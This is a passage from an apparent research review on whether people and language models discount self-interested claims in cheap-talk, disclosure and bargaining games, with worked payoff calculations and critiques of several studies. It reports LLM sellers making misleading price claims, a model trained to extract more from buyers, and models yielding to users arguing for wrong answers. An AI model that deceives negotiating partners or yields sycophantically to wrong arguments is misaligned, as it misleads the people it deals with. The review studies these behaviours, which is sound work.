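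Regret is the benchmark payoff minus the payoff the agent earned, so it measures how much the agent lost through its mistakes. Because a best response is too hard to compute in MixTalk, Mahmud and colleagues compared each receiver with whichever receiver did best in the same case against the same sender. They averaged this gap over the cases for each sender, then reported each receiver's largest average.

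This version of regret is always above zero for a rational agent that sometimes has bad luck. Take the $8,000 car with a 60 percent chance of a sound gearbox, and suppose every owner claims to have one. A rational agent walks away and a credulous one buys. When the gearbox is sound, buying is better by $2,000, so the rational agent's average regret is $1,200. The credulous agent's is $1,600. The measure ranks the two agents correctly in this case, but it greatly overstates the rational agent's shortcomings.

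Correlation with a rational model, which Oktar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use, does not measure the overall level of trust, and an error in that level can be costly. Suppose an agent's confidence is always halfway between the correct probability and certainty. When 20, 50 or 90 percent of sellers are honest, its confidence in the older car is 67, 73 or 91 percent. These figures correlate perfectly with the correct ones, but the agent buys in all three markets when buying is worthwhile only in the one with 90 percent honest sellers.

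Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general readiness to yield. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, apply it to language models. They took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and questions that it consistently answered incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the former and the right answer to the latter. Let H be the share of cases in which the model yields when the user is right, and F the share in which it yields when the user is wrong. Then

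d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the model yields readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant.

| Agent | Yields when the adviser is right | Yields when the adviser is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
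| B | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

Agent B looks more careful than agent A but is no better at telling good advice from bad. A study that counted only how often agents yielded to bad advice would rate B and C equally. d′ is hard to estimate reliably when an agent almost always yields. Llama 3.3 70B yielded to at least 96 percent of the challenges whether the user was right or wrong, which left too little variation for a reliable estimate.

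A c of zero may sound neutral, but the best value depends on how often advisers are right and what is at stake. If a share r of advice is right, following it gains G when it is right and costs L when it is wrong, then the best value is

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(1 − r)L ÷ (rG)]

Suppose an agent with a d′ of 1 receives advice that is right 30 percent of the time. It gains $2,000 when it follows good advice and loses $2,000 when it follows bad advice. The best c is 0.85. The agent then follows 36 percent of the good advice and 9 percent of the bad, and gains about $94 per case. With a c of zero it would lose about $17 per case, which is worse than ignoring all advice.

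Basta and colleagues assume that a vigilant model's d′ and c stay the same whatever authority the user claims, because the model can't check the claim and the user has no record of reliability. This assumption is reasonable if false experts are as common as real ones. But if users who claim expertise are right more often than others, a rational model should yield to them more readily. Basta and colleagues acknowledge a similar complication in their citation test, where users cited real textbooks when they were right and invented ones when they were wrong. A model that recognised a real title therefore had a good reason to yield.

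### What an experiment has to specify

Suppose a seller says a car is sound, and a model raises its confidence that this is true from 30 to 60 percent. The model is too trusting if half of sellers are honest, because its confidence should then be 46 percent, but too sceptical if nine in ten are honest, because it should then be 81 percent. An experimenter who doesn't specify what share of sellers are honest can't tell which error the model made.

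The prior matters just as much. If a model thought half of such cars were sound before it read the listing, and half of sellers are honest, it should then put the chance that this car is sound at 67 percent. The experimenter therefore has to state the prior, or ask for the model's own estimate before showing it the claim.

Whether a belief justifies a purchase depends on the payoffs. If a buyer is 46 percent confident that a car is sound, buying it loses him $154 on average when a faulty car would cost him $2,000, but gains him $654 when it would cost him only $500. A model that buys without knowing this cost may have correct beliefs about the seller but a wrong guess about the cost.

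The experimenter also has to state the seller's incentives, or judge the model only by what it could have inferred about them. A model that hasn't been told about a commission can't discount for its exact size, though it may have reason to suspect one. If the experimenter wrote the claims in advance, no seller chose them expecting a sceptical reader. The benchmark is then the best response to the mix of honest and dishonest claims in the experiment, and a model that applies the equilibrium discount may be too sceptical.

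## How do people compare with the benchmark?

Since the 1990s, economists have tested theories of strategic communication in laboratory games where both players know the prior, the payoffs and the sender's bias. Senders usually reveal more, and receivers rely more on what they are told, than any equilibrium allows. Economists call this overcommunication. The receivers' extra trust sometimes earns and sometimes loses them money.

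### A guessing game with a biased adviser

Cai and Wang ran one of the best-known tests, mostly with undergraduates in Los Angeles, and reported it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (working paper 2003, journal article 2006). A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability and showed the number to the sender, who then sent the receiver one of these five numbers as a message. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned 110 points for matching the true number, 10 fewer if she was off by one and 70 fewer if off by four. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a bias d. No two people played together more than once, and both players saw the true number after each round.

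The table shows the correlation between messages and the true number, and between receivers' choices and the messages. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Bias d | True number and message: equilibrium | Actual | Message and choice: equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
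| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

The equilibrium figures are for the most informative equilibrium. As the theory predicts, people communicated less when their interests were further apart. But at a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, senders still revealed information and receivers used it.

### Trust that pays and trust that costs

With a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would expect to earn 71.6 points. The actual receivers averaged 65.8, so they would have done better not to read the messages. Yet the messages were worth reading:

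| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers who saw a "9" chose 6.6 on average, so few can have taken it literally, but they still moved about 1.7 times as far from 5 as the message justified. Receivers who saw a "5" did not lower their choices enough, given that 44 percent of the senders who wrote it had seen a 1.

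These averages combine people who used very different rules. For a session in which 32 people played 31 rounds at this bias, Cai and Wang calculated what several rules would have earned against the actual senders. Believing every message would have earned 58.2 points, ignoring every message 71.6, and the best response 76.6. The best response was to choose 6 after a "9" and 3 after a "5". Both believing every message and the best response rely on messages more than equilibrium allows, but only believing every message earns less than ignoring them. Three of the 32 people were fairly consistent believers, and nine were closest to the best response.

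The harm from misplaced trust also depends on the payoffs. In two further sessions, where large errors led to smaller losses, receivers' choices still followed the messages, but the receivers earned about as much as they would have by ignoring them.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, found a case where trusting the sender raised receivers' average earnings. They recruited 240 students in Hong Kong, 160 of them for the main version. The sender saw a colour, blue or green, and wrote "blue", "green" or "either blue or green". The receiver earned 80 points for guessing the colour right, 10 for guessing wrong and 50 for not guessing. When the colour was blue, the sender also wanted the receiver to guess it. When it was green, the sender earned 50 if the receiver didn't guess, 30 if she guessed blue and 10 if she guessed green. In equilibrium the receiver never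 guesses and always earns 50, but the actual receivers averaged 57.6.

Receivers could have earned more, about 65 points, by giving the best response to each of the three messages. When the colour was green, 43 percent of senders lied and wrote "blue", while 53 percent wrote "either". "Blue" was therefore true 75 percent of the time, and guessing blue after it was worth 62.5 points on average. When the sender wrote "either", the colour was green 92 percent of the time, so guessing green was worth about 74 points. Yet the most common response to "either" was not to guess, as if the message were uninformative.

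It is harder to say whether receivers trust too much when they don't know the sender's incentives. *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) reports an experiment in which each sender told a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. The senders always had a reason to lie, but the receivers did not know this, and most followed the advice. The evidence that people are too credulous is stronger in an investment game described in *Information Asymmetry and Deception*, where 66 percent of the people receiving investments sent false messages and almost half of the investors believed what they were told.

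### People who trust too little

In the colour game, 38 percent of the receivers who read "blue" did not guess blue. Those who declined to guess were following the equilibrium, but gave up 12.5 points on average because the senders were more honest than the equilibrium predicts. The 11 people in Cai and Wang's session who usually ignored the messages also lost points by following the equilibrium, since always choosing 5 would have earned five points less than the best response.

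*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Li and Peeters as evidence of "overcautiousness", in which receivers give signals too little weight because they dislike risk or distrust people in general. Some senders exploit such distrust. According to Lafky and colleagues, Sutter (2009) found that a significant proportion of senders in Gneezy's game told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. Counting every true message as honest would miss these attempts to deceive.

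### Limited steps of reasoning

One explanation for overcommunication is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Crawford (2003) built a model of communication in which the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes him. Each more sophisticated sender responds to the receiver one step below him, and each receiver responds to the sender on her own step. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, the steps are as follows:

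| Step | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the true number | Believes the message |
| 1 | Adds 4, up to a maximum of 9 | Chooses 1 after "5", 3 after "7" and 7 after "9" |
| 2 | Always writes "9" | Always chooses 5 |

The players reach babbling by the second step, so overcommunication comes from people who stop earlier. Cai and Wang placed two of the 32 senders at step 0, eight at step 1 and ten at step 2. Another four came closest to the best response to the actual receivers, and eight fitted no type.

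A mixture of these types reproduced the average payoffs and correlations well, but only after the researchers assumed that the people they couldn't classify acted randomly half the time. A rival model, in which people have correct beliefs but make mistakes, fitted some of these figures better but others worse. It predicted a correlation of 0.40 between messages and choices, compared with an actual correlation of 0.53 and the mixture's prediction of 0.52. It also predicted that senders would earn 23.5 points, but they actually earned 37.4, and the mixture predicted 35.8.

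Other experiments also support this explanation. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) found that the way senders' eyes moved over the payoffs was consistent with limited reasoning. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated that game with Taiwanese participants and again found overcommunication and players at different steps of reasoning. Play was closer to equilibrium in a simplified version with three possible states instead of five, as one would expect if some people had found the original game too difficult.

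But limited reasoning does not fully explain how people behave. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), two senders with private biases wrote to the same receiver and exaggerated more and more over time. Models of step-by-step reasoning or of learning from experience only partly explained this. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a similar pattern across 25 years of experiments, in which senders add an amount to the true state. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested as senders behaved similarly.

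Receivers don't reliably improve with experience either. In Cai and Wang's long session, receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, with no clear trend in between. Cai and Wang contrast this with an experiment by Blume and colleagues (2001), in which receivers did become less gullible. Participants there played 60 rounds, met the same partners about ten times each and could see a summary of how other pairs had played.

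### Cursed equilibrium and the meaning of silence

Another explanation is that people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what they know. Eyster and Rabin (2005) called the resulting outcome a cursed equilibrium. For a receiver whose degree of cursedness is χ, a number from 0 to 1, the estimate after a message is

estimate = χ × prior estimate + (1 − χ) × correct estimate

This gives a simple prediction about sellers who stay silent. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, every seller can prove his quality for free, and sellers below a cut-off t stay silent. The silent sellers' average quality is t/2, while the receiver's estimate is χ/2 + (1 − χ)t/2. A seller at the cut-off must do equally well by proving his quality or staying silent, so this estimate equals t. It follows that

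t = χ ÷ (1 + χ)

With χ = 0.5, a third of sellers stay silent. The receiver thinks their average quality is 1/3 when it is 1/6. For any χ above zero, she rates silent sellers at twice their true average quality, and unraveling is never complete.

Experiments on disclosure show the same kind of error. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) showed senders a number from 1 to 5, which they could reveal or withhold but not misreport. Receivers gained by guessing the number accurately, while senders gained when the guess was high. Senders revealed high numbers and often withheld lower ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers. This error depended on the lack of repeated feedback. Receivers may learn more easily from silence than from a claim of "9" in Cai and Wang's game, because withheld numbers keep turning out to be low, whereas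 senders could claim "9" whatever the true number was.

People at least recognise the value of proof. In experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, senders were more informative and receivers more responsive when information was verifiable. Senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts in the verifiable treatments and less in the others. This differs from Cai and Wang's result, perhaps because some of Frechette's treatments let senders commit to a reporting rule, and people may not have taken full advantage of that option.

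A fully cursed receiver and the literal believer at step 0 both ignore silence, but they react differently to a cheap-talk claim. The believer accepts it completely, while the fully cursed receiver doesn't move at all. Cursedness can therefore explain why receivers moved too little after a "5", but not why they moved too far after a "9".

Cursedness can still lead senders to reveal more. In the repair example, a garage with a bias of $250 cannot credibly tell a rational agent anything about the cost. If the agent's χ is 0.5, the garage can credibly report whether the job costs more or less than $167. The agent budgets $542 after the high message and $292 after the low one. The low budget is far above the $83 average for such jobs, so a garage with a cheap job loses less by admitting it.

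### A taste for honesty

Senders may also reveal too much because they dislike lying. In an experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007), receivers could pay to punish senders. People who punished liars also told the truth more often than a model of self-interested but error-prone players predicted, while people who let lies pass behaved as self-interested players would. This suggests that only some people value honesty for its own sake, so a receiver's trust may be a correct response to a mix of honest and self-interested senders.

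Lafky and colleagues designed the colour game to find out whether senders tell the truth out of honesty or strategy. They put players in teams of two, asked each player what they expected the other side to do and why, and showed the answers to their teammate before both made their choices. The computer then used one teammate's choice, so each had a reason to explain their thinking. They found that 93 percent of true messages were also the most profitable ones, given what the senders expected receivers to do. In their written reasons, 95 percent of senders mentioned payoffs and only 6 percent mentioned wanting to be honest. Only 7 percent expected receivers to ignore messages, as they would in equilibrium. Most senders were therefore pursuing their own interests, but their beliefs about receivers differed from those in equilibrium.

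This evidence is weaker when the colour was blue, because telling the truth was then also profitable. When it was green, 89 percent of true messages were still the most profitable choice, but nearly all of them were "either", which also let the sender avoid an outright lie. A separate task gave some support to honesty as a motive. Players rolled two dice and were asked to report the lower number, earning more for a higher report. Of the senders who reported honestly, 89 percent also sent true messages in the colour game, compared with 75 percent of those who lied about the dice. But more than half of the lies about green were unprofitable given the sender's own expectations, so those senders were not lying reluctantly for money.

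Some people lie even when they have nothing to gain. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which the sender sometimes earned the same whatever the receiver did, but telling the truth would have left the receiver with more than the sender. Many senders lied in this situation, which the researchers attribute to a dislike of earning less than the receiver. A receiver who assumes that a sender with no stake will tell the truth would trust these senders too much. Lafky and colleagues found no sign that concern for the other side's earnings affected behaviour, but their game did not include this situation.

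### Human-like and rational are different standards

Human results show how large a receiver's errors typically are, which helps in judging a language model's errors in the same game. They also show how people write messages, so an evaluator can calculate the best response to real senders. But a model that copied Cai and Wang's receivers perfectly would earn 65.8 points, less than a model that ignored every message. A model that responded optimally to the same senders would earn more but resemble people less. If an evaluator measures only how closely a model resembles people, the model can score well by repeating their mistakes.

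A model can also differ from people without being more rational. Lore and Heydari had small language models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated cooperation game, and report that the models departed from both theory and human behaviour. But they mainly measured how erratically cooperation changed from round to round, not whether the models believed one another.

People also behave differently in different games. Lafky and colleagues had the same students play a second game in which the sender announced which side of a coin he would choose, and one player's gain was the other's loss. Receivers averaged 30.6 points, about the same as the equilibrium payoff of 30. A model that ignored messages in both games would resemble these students in the coin game but trust less than they did in the colour game.

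## Do language models discount claims when the sender's interests are stated?

Language models generally give a claim less weight when the prompt says that its sender gains from being believed, but it is much less clear that they discount it by the right amount. Three studies have tested models as receivers in increasingly demanding settings: rating a recommendation, haggling over a price, and deciding which of a sender's claims to check.

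### Advice and stolen answers

Wu and colleagues started with a two-player game in which, among people, competition made advice less honest and less influential. Each player sees pictures of blue and yellow circles and has to work out the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. Both sets of pictures have the same answers, but the first player's are easier. The second player guesses, sees a number from the first player and can then revise the guess. That number is either advice the first player chose to send or the first player's real answer, shown without the first player knowing. The payoffs range from cooperative, where both players win if either is right, to competitive, where only the player with more correct answers wins.

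GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. Both models moved less towards advice than towards an answer they had secretly seen, and less when the game was competitive. This is the right pattern, because a rival has a reason to send a wrong number as advice but can't falsify an answer he doesn't know anyone has seen.

Both models moved further when they reasoned step by step before answering, in most cases more than 60 percent of the way to the other player's number. People moved about a third of the way. Wu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can inadvertently increase trust, but the longer move may have been justified. People's first guesses in this game were right 55 percent of the time, while GPT-4o's were right less than 20 percent of the time and Claude's just over 40 percent. A player whose own guess is usually wrong should move further towards the number given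 by someone with easier pictures. How much further depends on how often the advice was honest, so the size of the move alone can't show whether it was justified.

### Sixteen recommenders

In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten language models the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive that Oktar and colleagues had given to people. In the credit card scenario, for example, the adviser ranged from a stranger to a romantic partner and the referral bonus from $0 to $1,000. Each language model rated the card from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how attractive each payment would be. The researchers fed these two sets of ratings into the rational model of vigilance and compared its predictions with the card ratings. Each language model answered both as the listener and as an assistant to a user who had heard the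 recommendation.

The table gives the correlations with the rational model, averaged over scenarios, when the researchers did not ask for reasoning before the answer.

| Language model | As the listener | As a user's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.79 | −0.14 |
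| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −0.02 | 0.47 |

Across all prompts, the four larger models without built-in reasoning had average correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for the three small models and 0.33 to 0.72 for the three reasoning models. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less vigilant, but the table suggests a narrower conclusion. As listeners, the reasoning models did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash. They fell behind mainly as assistants, and DeepSeek-R1 lost all sensitivity to the adviser's motives in that role. The researchers also sampled the reasoning models only 10 times per question, compared with 40 or 80 for the others, and noisier averages tend to lower a correlation. The weakness in the assistant role still matters because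 a purchasing agent acts as someone's assistant.

All ten models are from 2024 or early 2025 and several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The format also made the task easy, because each model rated all 16 recommenders in a single conversation and only the relationship and the payment changed between questions.

These correlations ignore the overall level of trust. They also use predictions made from each language model's own ratings, so a model that thought strangers were devoted to its welfare would score well as long as it trusted them accordingly.

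The experiment also cannot distinguish reasoning about motives from the shortcut of subtracting the adviser's incentive from his benevolence. That shortcut clearly fails only when the adviser shares the bonus with the listener, and Wu and colleagues used only the version in which the adviser keeps it. However, they found that people's ratings matched those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash better than they matched the rational model fitted to those language models. The language models may therefore share some of people's rules of thumb.

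### Sponsored videos

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and used GPT-4o to replace the brand names with generic descriptions. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how much the channel cared about its viewers. Across four ways of asking each language model, the correlations between its answers and the rational model's ran from −0.01 to 0.19.

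These figures look like near-total blindness to motives, but a perfectly vigilant reader could also score this low. In the credit card scenario, nothing varied except the adviser and the payment. In the videos, every channel had a sponsor, while the products ranged from VPN software to nutrition powder. Suppose a vigilant reader's quality ratings vary by 3 points because of differences in motive and by 15 points because of unrelated differences between products, both measured as standard deviations. The correlation with a model that considers only motives would then be

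3 ÷ √(3² + 15²) = 0.20

If motives accounted for 20 points and products for 5, it would be 0.97. Wu and colleagues mention that the language models may have used information about competence that the rational model leaves out.

Part of the shortfall seems to be due to inattention. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's motives raised all twelve correlations, though none went above 0.31. With that sentence included, the correlation was higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest in ten of twelve comparisons, and in the other two neither group showed a correlation. Motives seem to influence a model's answer less when they are buried in a long sales pitch than when the question states them.

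### Haggling over groceries

A model loses nothing by rating a claim too trustingly. In the game in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), newer models could pay too much if they believed a false claim. The goods are groceries such as rice, bread and tinned tuna. The buyer has a maximum price it should pay, and the seller has a minimum price it should accept. The buyer's limit is always higher, and the difference is the gain they can share. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

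Five models each bargained against copies of themselves, 80 times under each of four information conditions. In two conditions, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range that contained its opponent's. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, read the messages and rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4. The informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, where 1 means misleading claims short of an outright lie.

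| Model | Uninformed buyer: credulity | Uninformed buyer: share of the gain | Uninformed seller: credulity | Uninformed seller: share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

The uninformed agents scored as mildly credulous, yet they took most of the gain in every case. When both sides knew both limits, buyers took 50 to 56 percent of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the uninformed side's concessions pushed prices against it, but their figures show the reverse. Elsewhere they say that the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed one concedes towards it, which does fit the figures. Across the ten cases in the table, credulity was almost unrelated to the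 share of the gain (a correlation of about 0.14).

The reason may be that the judge rated the conversation rather than the bids. On its scale, 2 means an agent evaluates claims critically and tends to question what it can't verify, and 3 means it tends to trust and doesn't push back. A buyer who politely let a false claim pass and repeated its own price might score 3 and lose nothing. Every seller wants the buyer to think the seller's limit is high, so an unsupported statement about that limit deserves little weight. The midpoint of 2 comes from instructions telling the judge what careful bargaining looks like, and was not calculated as the rational response.

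The scores also fell, to between 1.44 and 2.05, when neither side knew the other's limit. The seller has as much reason to exaggerate its limit then as when it is the only informed party, and the buyer is no better able to check. The drop may come partly from the judge's instructions, which stressed the gap in information in one condition and asked for four ratings instead of two in the other.

In one of these bargains, the seller's claim may well have cost the buyer money. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread, and the buyer could pay up to $2.64. The seller wrote that it could not go below $2.30. The buyer knew that the seller's limit was equally likely to fall anywhere between $1.20 and $2.35, so the prior probability of a limit of at least $2.30 was about 4 percent. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74 percent of the gain. On average, though,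 Opus 4.7 buyers took slightly more of the gain than sellers in this condition.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe the success of the uninformed side as the opposite of what game theory predicts. That depends on who can make a final offer. Take rice, where the seller's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1.20 and $2.10, and a buyer who would pay up to $2.55. An informed seller with the last word would ask for almost $2.55. If the uninformed buyer has the last word, its best bid p is the one that maximises

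(2.55 − p) × (p − 1.20) ÷ 0.90

which is about $1.88. Three quarters of sellers would accept, and the buyer could expect about 51 cents, or 56 percent of the average gain available. In the actual game, both sides name prices at once, and many different prices can be equilibria. An uninformed agent with most of the gain is therefore not evidence of irrationality on either side.

The buyer's clearest mistake came after the seller was trained. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more as an informed seller, then had it bargain with an untrained copy. One of the two training methods raised the average price above the buyer's limit. The buyer had been taking 63 percent of the gain and now lost money on average, although it could have secured zero by refusing to trade. This is worse than the no-message payoff, yet the buyer's credulity score hardly changed. With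 the other training method, the buyer lost less but its credulity score rose by 0.46. An evaluator who relied on the judge's credulity scores would have concluded that the less damaging seller had made its buyer more gullible.

### Paying to check a claim

In MixTalk, the game about used cars, job applicants and insurance claims, the models receive much fuller information about incentives. The prompt gives both sides' payoffs, the importance of each attribute, and whether the sender wants the receiver's estimate of that attribute to be accurate or simply high. The receiver then has to decide which checkable claims are worth checking.

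Across all cases, Mahmud and colleagues found average receiver payoffs of 0.56 for GPT-5-mini, 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.49 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.38 for Kimi K2 Thinking and −0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini. A rating based on head-to-head comparisons puts Gemini first instead of GPT-5-mini. The next table breaks down the results for the cases with 12 attributes.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff | Claims rejected, by weight | True claims rejected, by weight |
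|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Apart from rounding, the payoff is accuracy minus the cost of checks. The five models were about equally accurate, so their ranking mostly reflects how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini, the only model Mahmud and colleagues class as non-reasoning, came last because it bought checks that cost more than they were worth. Its last place weakens the earlier suggestion that reasoning makes models worse receivers.

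GPT-4.1-mini certainly did worse here than if it had ignored the sender, because its payoff was negative. A receiver that makes no checks can't score below zero, since accuracy is never negative and it loses no points for checking. The comparison is harder for the other four. Each attribute takes a value from 0 to 4. If all five values were equally likely, guessing 2 every time would score 0.70 on attributes that the sender wants to inflate, where near misses earn partial credit, and 0.20 on the rest, where only an exact match counts. A receiver that guessed would therefore score between 0.20 and 0.70, depending on the mix of attributes. The best receivers' payoffs lie inside that range, so it is uncertain whether even they gained anything from reading and checking the messages.

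### Doubting true claims

By weight, 39 percent of the claims that GPT-5-mini rejected were true, compared with 26 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 12 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's low figure is expected, given how much it checked. Its payoff shows that a model can lose more by avoiding false rejections than by making them.

The count also exaggerates the error, because it treats any departure from a true claim as a rejection. Suppose a sender claims a 4 for an attribute he wants to inflate, and the receiver thinks the value has a 40 percent chance of being 4 and a 30 percent chance each of being 3 or 2. The estimate with the smallest expected error is 3. If the value turns out to be 4, an answer of 3 counts as rejecting a true claim, just as an answer of 0 would. A receiver that lowers every claim the sender wants to inflate by one step, as a rational one often should, would be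 counted as rejecting all the true ones.

### What the models made of silence

Senders in MixTalk can omit attributes, but the receiver still has to estimate them. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far these estimates fell below the prior mean, weighted by importance. In the 12-attribute cases, the gap ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.10 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the 24-attribute cases, it was between −0.02 and 0.00 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The models seem to have largely ignored omissions, as many people do in disclosure experiments. But every explicit claim reduces the sender's payoff, so a sender may also omit an attribute to avoid this reduction.

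When disclosure is costly, senders below a threshold withhold their information, a rule that *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents unraveling only if it is so high that some senders would do worse by paying it than by letting the receiver assume the worst.

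The published averages give a rough idea of what claims cost in MixTalk. In the 12-attribute cases, Grok 4.1 Fast made claims about 92 percent of the attributes by weight, at a total cost of 0.17, or about 0.015 per claim. If all the attributes matter equally, raising the receiver's estimate of one attribute by one step is worth 1 ÷ (12 × 4), or 0.021, to the sender. A claim therefore costs about as much as the sender gains from three quarters of a step, or from about 1.1 steps in the 24-attribute cases.

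Now suppose the receiver can reliably check an attribute that the sender wants to inflate, all five values are equally likely, and making a claim lowers the sender's payoff by one step. If the receiver estimates an omitted attribute at 0.5, a sender with a 2 does better to disclose it, because 2 − 1 is more than 0.5, while a sender with a 1 does better to stay silent, because 1 − 1 is less than 0.5. The omitted values are therefore 0 and 1, whose average is 0.5, as the receiver assumed. The prior mean is 2, so silence about such an attribute should lower the estimate by 1.5 steps, even though making a claim lowers the sender's payoff.

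This assumes that the sender would not lie, and the rules make a first lie risky. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender loses everything it would have gained by persuasion, typically about 0.6. The most it can gain from one lie is about 0.08, so a one-in-seven chance of such a check should deter it. Receivers in these cases can check two to four of the six checkable attributes, but some of the checks are noisy and don't carry the penalty.

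Silence should be much weaker evidence about the other attributes. Half of them can't be checked, and a sender with a 0 can claim a 4 for the same price as a sender who has one, so neither a claim nor silence is good evidence there. For some of the rest, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be accurate and can save money by staying silent when the receiver's default guess is already right. The prior is a sensible estimate in both cases.

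If silence is bad news for a quarter of the omitted attributes, the average estimate for omitted attributes should fall by about 0.4 steps. Senders left out 28 percent of the attributes by weight in the smaller cases and 59 percent in the larger ones. Assuming the measure counts steps, it should be about 0.10 in the smaller cases and 0.22 in the larger. Only Grok 4.1 Fast reached 0.10 in the smaller cases, and the three models mentioned above fell far short of 0.22 in the larger ones. The costs of making claims therefore don't fully justify how little the models lowered their estimates, although staying near the prior was correct for most of what the senders left out.

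The comparison has weaknesses. A favourable claim about one attribute can raise the estimate of a related one that the sender omitted, which would hide some scepticism. The receiver was also instructed to fall back on the prior default if it had no relevant information, without being told that an omission might be informative. It would be best to compare the estimates with the true values of the omitted attributes, because the senders may not have hidden bad news as consistently as the theory assumes.

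The replays with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver give stronger evidence of a misreading. As claims became harder to verify, from automatic proof through the standard game to no checks at all, the receiver became less accurate and more pessimistic about omitted attributes. In theory it should have become less pessimistic, because an omission suggests bad news when every claim comes with proof but means little when the sender can claim anything without being checked. GPT-5-mini may have become more suspicious of everything when its sender lied more, instead of working out what each omission implied.

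### Rational responses in other persuasion games

A model may handle a motivated claim badly because it has trouble with motives or because it has trouble updating its beliefs in general. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested updating in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using transcripts of historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. The prosecution presents evidence over three rounds, and a language model acting as the court estimates the probability of guilt and decides whether to convict. A rational court should reach the same final belief regardless of the order of the evidence.

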